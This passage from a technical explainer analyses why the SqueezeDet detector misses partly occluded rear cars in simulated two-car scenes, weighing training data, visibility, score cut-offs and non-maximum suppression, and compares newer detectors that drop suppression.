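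| Non-maximum suppression deletes a correct box | The network produces a good box for the rear car, and a higher suppression threshold keeps it |
| Both cars need the same anchor | Misses concentrate where the two boxes have nearly the same centre and shape |
| Labels cover hidden parts of the car | The missed car has a box of its own, drawn around its visible part |
| The rear car is farther away | Recall stays low when the rear car moves sideways into full view |

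By the earlier estimates, at most about 43 of the 143 missed cars had a badly placed box of their own, so conflicting labels explain only a minority of the misses. The estimates also suggest that distance explains only a small part of the gap. In the T-junction rules that Kim and colleagues found, SqueezeDet failed more often when the first car was close. This is only weak evidence against distance as a cause, because those failures include false boxes as well as missed cars.

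### Too few overlapping cars in training

This explanation has the best evidence. When overlap images made up 30% of the training set, missed cars in the overlap set fell from about 143 to about 79 out of 800. The test images stayed the same, so at least 64 of the missed cars must have been visible enough to detect. If SqueezeDet missed front cars at its ordinary rate both before and after the change, misses among the 400 rear cars fell by about half, from 126 to 65.

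Wu and colleagues' training method for SqueezeDet suggests how a scarcity of overlapping cars in the training images could cause misses. Training lowers the confidence of every anchor that is not responsible for a car, and in most two-car images that includes the anchors near a car's edge. But when a second car stands close behind the first, the anchor responsible for the second car may be near the first car's edge.

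In the earlier example of two 1.9-metre-wide cars, with rear faces 15 and 22 metres away, the front car hides the centre of the rear car's box when the cars are offset sideways by less than 1.39 metres. The anchor that should detect the rear car then lies over pixels that show the front car. A network trained on few such images has mostly learned to give anchors in that position a low score.

The scarcity of overlap images in training may not fully explain the misses. Even when these images made up 30% of the training set, the recall gap between the two test sets still amounted to about 51 cars. The gains had nearly levelled off by then, so a higher proportion of overlap images in a 1,000-image training set would probably not close the gap, though a much larger training set might.

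### Too little of the rear car visible

If both cars have the library's average width of 2.2 metres and their rear faces are 15 and 22 metres away, the front car hides more than half of the rear one in about a quarter of the program's sideways range. Some of these rear cars may show too little for any detector to find. In the rest of the range, most of the rear car is visible, so a lack of pixels alone seems unlikely to explain a miss rate of around 31% for rear cars.

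Partial occlusion can also make the detector miss a car by lowering the box's score, which depends partly on the box's expected IoU with the true box. If the front car hides one side of the rear car, the visible part may be strong evidence of a car but weak evidence of where it ends. If the probability of an object is 0.95, the expected IoU is 0.5 and the car probability is 1, the final score is their product, 0.475.

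*squeezedet.py*, a script in Edward Kim's code repository that runs the detector, defines a cut-off of 0.5. At that value, the script would discard this box even though the network has almost certainly found a car. The Scenic experiments may have used a different cut-off. A lower one would keep more boxes like this one, but also more false ones.

The limit of 64 boxes per image could also remove a low-scoring box. But with only two cars in the picture, a box outside the top 64 would probably score too low to pass the cut-off anyway.

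### Whether suppression could delete the rear car's box

*Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2025) notes that the key assumption behind standard non-maximum suppression fails when neighbouring objects partly hide one another. Suppression may then delete a correct box for the rear car.

How often this happens depends on the threshold. *explain hyperparameters*, a set of notes on a program derived from SqueezeDet, gives an example threshold of 0.4 and the same limit of 64 boxes. The original detector probably used a similar threshold.

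In the worked scene, the true boxes of the two cars have an IoU of about 0.22 at the smallest sideways distance, 1.25 metres. This is well below the threshold of 0.4, so the detector would keep accurate boxes for both cars. Changing the distances to the cars makes little difference, as the IoU never exceeds 0.23 with the same flat rectangles.

Pairs of wider cars have an IoU closer to the threshold. Two Grangers as near to each other as the collision rule allows have an IoU of about 0.36 when the front one is 15 metres away. Near the far edge of the field of view, their IoU is just under 0.39.

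But suppression compares predicted boxes, which may differ from the true ones. The next table uses the 1.9-metre cars at a sideways distance of 1.25 metres and assumes the front car's predicted box is exact.

| Predicted box for the rear car | IoU with the front car's box | IoU with the rear car's true box |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Shifted towards the front car by a third of its width | 0.41 | 0.50 |
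| A quarter wider on the front car's side and a third taller | 0.41 | 0.60 |

The shifted box would not count as a detection even without suppression, because its IoU with the true box is not above 0.5. The enlarged box would count, but suppression would delete it. So in this scene, suppression causes a miss only when the rear car's box is rather loose. A miss from suppression is even less likely if SqueezeDet draws the box around only the visible part of the rear car, because the two boxes then overlap less.

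When the camera sees the cars at an angle, even accurate boxes can overlap enough to exceed the suppression threshold. At 30 degrees to their length, each car looks about 4.1 metres wide instead of 1.9, because much of its side is visible. The program still places the second car only 1.25 to 2.75 metres from the line of sight. If the cars' centres are 15 and 22 metres away and the sideways distance is 1.25 metres, the true boxes have an IoU of about 0.42, so suppression would delete one even if the network drew both perfectly. At a sideways distance of 1.75 metres, the IoU falls to 0.34 and suppression keeps both.

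Such views can occur on bends, at junctions, or on wide roads when both cars are far to one side of the picture. How common they are in the overlap set is unknown.

Suppression of accurate boxes cannot explain the 64 or so misses that disappeared after training with overlap images, though it may explain some of the 79 that remained. Adding those images to the training set changed neither the suppression threshold nor the true boxes in the test images. It could have prevented some deletions by making loose boxes tighter, but it could not have stopped the deletion of boxes that were already accurate.

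### Competition for grid positions and anchors

*Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* also addresses ambiguous anchors, which could reasonably belong to more than one object. It proposes changing how training assigns anchors to objects and how much weight each anchor gets.

In SqueezeDet, two cars conflict directly only if the same anchor has the largest IoU with both. The geometry of the overlap program makes this unlikely. Grid positions are only 16 pixels apart, and the rear car can be at most about 33 metres away. If the picture spans 80 degrees, a sideways distance of 1.25 metres takes up about 42 pixels at 22 metres and 28 pixels at 33 metres, so the centres of the two boxes are nearest to different grid positions. The rear car also looks smaller, so a different anchor shape may suit it better.

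Even if the cars don't share an anchor, they can interfere with each other's detection. Features at neighbouring grid positions come from overlapping parts of the image, so the front car may dominate the features that the network uses to predict the rear one. We can't tell from Fremont and colleagues' published scores how often this happens.

### Inspecting boxes before suppression

Fremont and colleagues did not separate these mechanisms. They measured precision and recall on the final boxes, so a missing box lowers recall equally whether the network never produced it or a later step deleted it.

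To check whether suppression removed the rear car's box, a researcher could save all 16,848 boxes for each image before suppression and look at the ones near each missed rear car. This needs little new code, because *squeezedet.py* filters the network's boxes, scores and classes in a separate step, and the researcher could save them before that step.

| Boxes near the missed rear car before filtering | Likely explanation |
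|---|---|
| One with a high score and an IoU above 0.5 with the label | Suppression deleted it |
| One with an IoU above 0.5 but a low score | Too few training examples, too little visible, or too far away |
| One that fits the visible part but not the label | Conflicting labels |
| None that fits either | The network did not locate the car, perhaps because of interference from the front one |

Suppose 15 of 120 missed rear cars had a good box with a high score, and 70 had a good box with a low score. Non-maximum suppression would then explain only one miss in eight. To investigate the 70 low scores, a researcher could retrain the network with overlap images and compare the scores for the same cars. If scores rose for cars 30% hidden but not for cars 70% hidden, a shortage of overlap images in the original training data would better explain the first group's low scores, and a lack of visible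 pixels would better explain the second's.

A quicker check is to raise the suppression threshold from 0.4 to, say, 0.6 and run the same trained networks again. If a missed car reappears, suppression had removed it. Precision would probably fall, because more duplicate boxes would remain. Hosang, Benenson and Schiele, in *Learning Non-Maximum Suppression (NMS)*, attribute this trade-off between recall and precision to the use of a fixed threshold.

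### Detectors without non-maximum suppression

SqueezeDet dates from 2016, and researchers have since changed or removed the suppression step. *Soft-NMS* (2017), an early fix that needs no extra training, lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting it, so the detector can still report a second car with a high score.

Many newer detectors don't need suppression. Query-based detectors, for example, have a fixed number of slots called queries, each of which can output one object or nothing. Training matches each labelled object to exactly one query and penalizes the other queries for outputting anything. The network learns to avoid duplicates this way, so no fixed rule deletes a box because it overlaps another.

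The network still has to determine whether two similar predictions describe one car or two. If it gets this wrong, it can lose the rear car even without a suppression step. *CrowdQuery* (2025) notes that detectors of this type also had difficulty in crowded scenes, which led researchers to adapt them.

*Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), a review of the YOLO family of detectors, warns that using queries instead of non-maximum suppression does not by itself resolve severe occlusion. The medium and large versions of YOLO27 take this approach. The review lists competition between queries and the way training assigns them to objects in crowded images as open problems.

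*Order Matters* (2026) compares ways of handling duplicate boxes on CrowdHuman, a benchmark of crowded images with heavily overlapping boxes. Suppression with a threshold of 0.7 lowered AP by 0.1 to 0.3 points, while thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 typically raised it by 0.1 to 0.2 points. A method that handles duplicates inside the network raised it by 0.8 to 1.1 points. These effects are small, but a threshold of 0.4 would delete many more boxes than any of the thresholds tested.

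*YOLOv11-Litchi* (2025) allows a more direct comparison. It reports how often several detectors missed litchi fruit in drone images. YOLOv10 can work without non-maximum suppression, while YOLOv11 normally uses it.

| Detector | Missed when other fruit hid part of the litchi | Missed when branches or leaves did |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10s | 18.3% | 19.7% |
| YOLOv11s | 19.4% | 18.7% |

Leaves get no fruit boxes, so a leaf cannot cause suppression to delete a litchi's box. If suppression were the main problem, YOLOv11s should miss far fewer fruits behind leaves than behind other fruits. The miss rates are almost the same, which suggests that both detectors struggle mainly with the occlusion itself. The comparison is not fully controlled, because leaves may hide more of each fruit than other fruits do.

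### How much current detectors lose

Detectors in studies from 2025 and 2026 still miss many more objects when something partly hides them. The pedestrian detector that Onyenweaku and colleagues tested on KITTI, described earlier, was a version of YOLOv8, which is much newer than SqueezeDet. *GateTrace* (2026) measured how often tracking systems recovered the crossings of people at different levels of visibility in crowd videos.

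| Study | What it counted | Missed when clearly visible | Missed when partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|

| *GateTrace* | Crossings by people in crowds | 1–2% | 53–61% at the lowest visibility |
| *YOLOv11-Litchi*, detector YOLOv10s | Litchi fruit | more than 9.9% | 18.3% behind other fruit |

The *GateTrace* figures come from three trackers that share one detector, so they overstate the detector's misses if the trackers sometimes lose people it found. One tracker, ByteTrack, missed 54% of crossings at the lowest visibility, 17% and 9% at the two middle levels, and 2% at the highest. We would expect this gradual decline if occlusion causes the misses, but people who are hard to see in a crowd may also be farther from the camera.

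Some large models that find objects from a text description also have trouble with partly hidden objects. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) describes tests of OWLv2, SAM 3 and Grounding DINO on cluttered objects of the kind a robot might handle. When the target object was heavily occluded, almost none of their confident detections were on it. The confidence scores of OWLv2 and SAM 3 tended to fall as less of the target was visible, but Grounding DINO's scores did not correlate with visibility. Grounding DINO often put a box around the whole cluster instead of the named object.

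None of these studies measures how often current detectors miss partly hidden cars, so they give no current figure to compare with SqueezeDet's 82.1% recall. *PAVE* (2025) does use driving data, and its YOLO detector scored lower on motorcycles and bicycles than on cars. The paper attributes the lower scores mainly to long distances or partial occlusion, without separating the two.

A researcher could use the two Scenic programs to fill this gap. According to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, the two smallest versions of YOLO27 can run with or without suppression. The researcher could train one of them on ordinary two-car images and test it in both modes on the two-car and overlap sets. If recall on overlapping cars were 88% with suppression and 93% without, and recall on ordinary pairs were 97% in both modes, the suppression-based mode would account for about five of the nine points lost to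 overlap.
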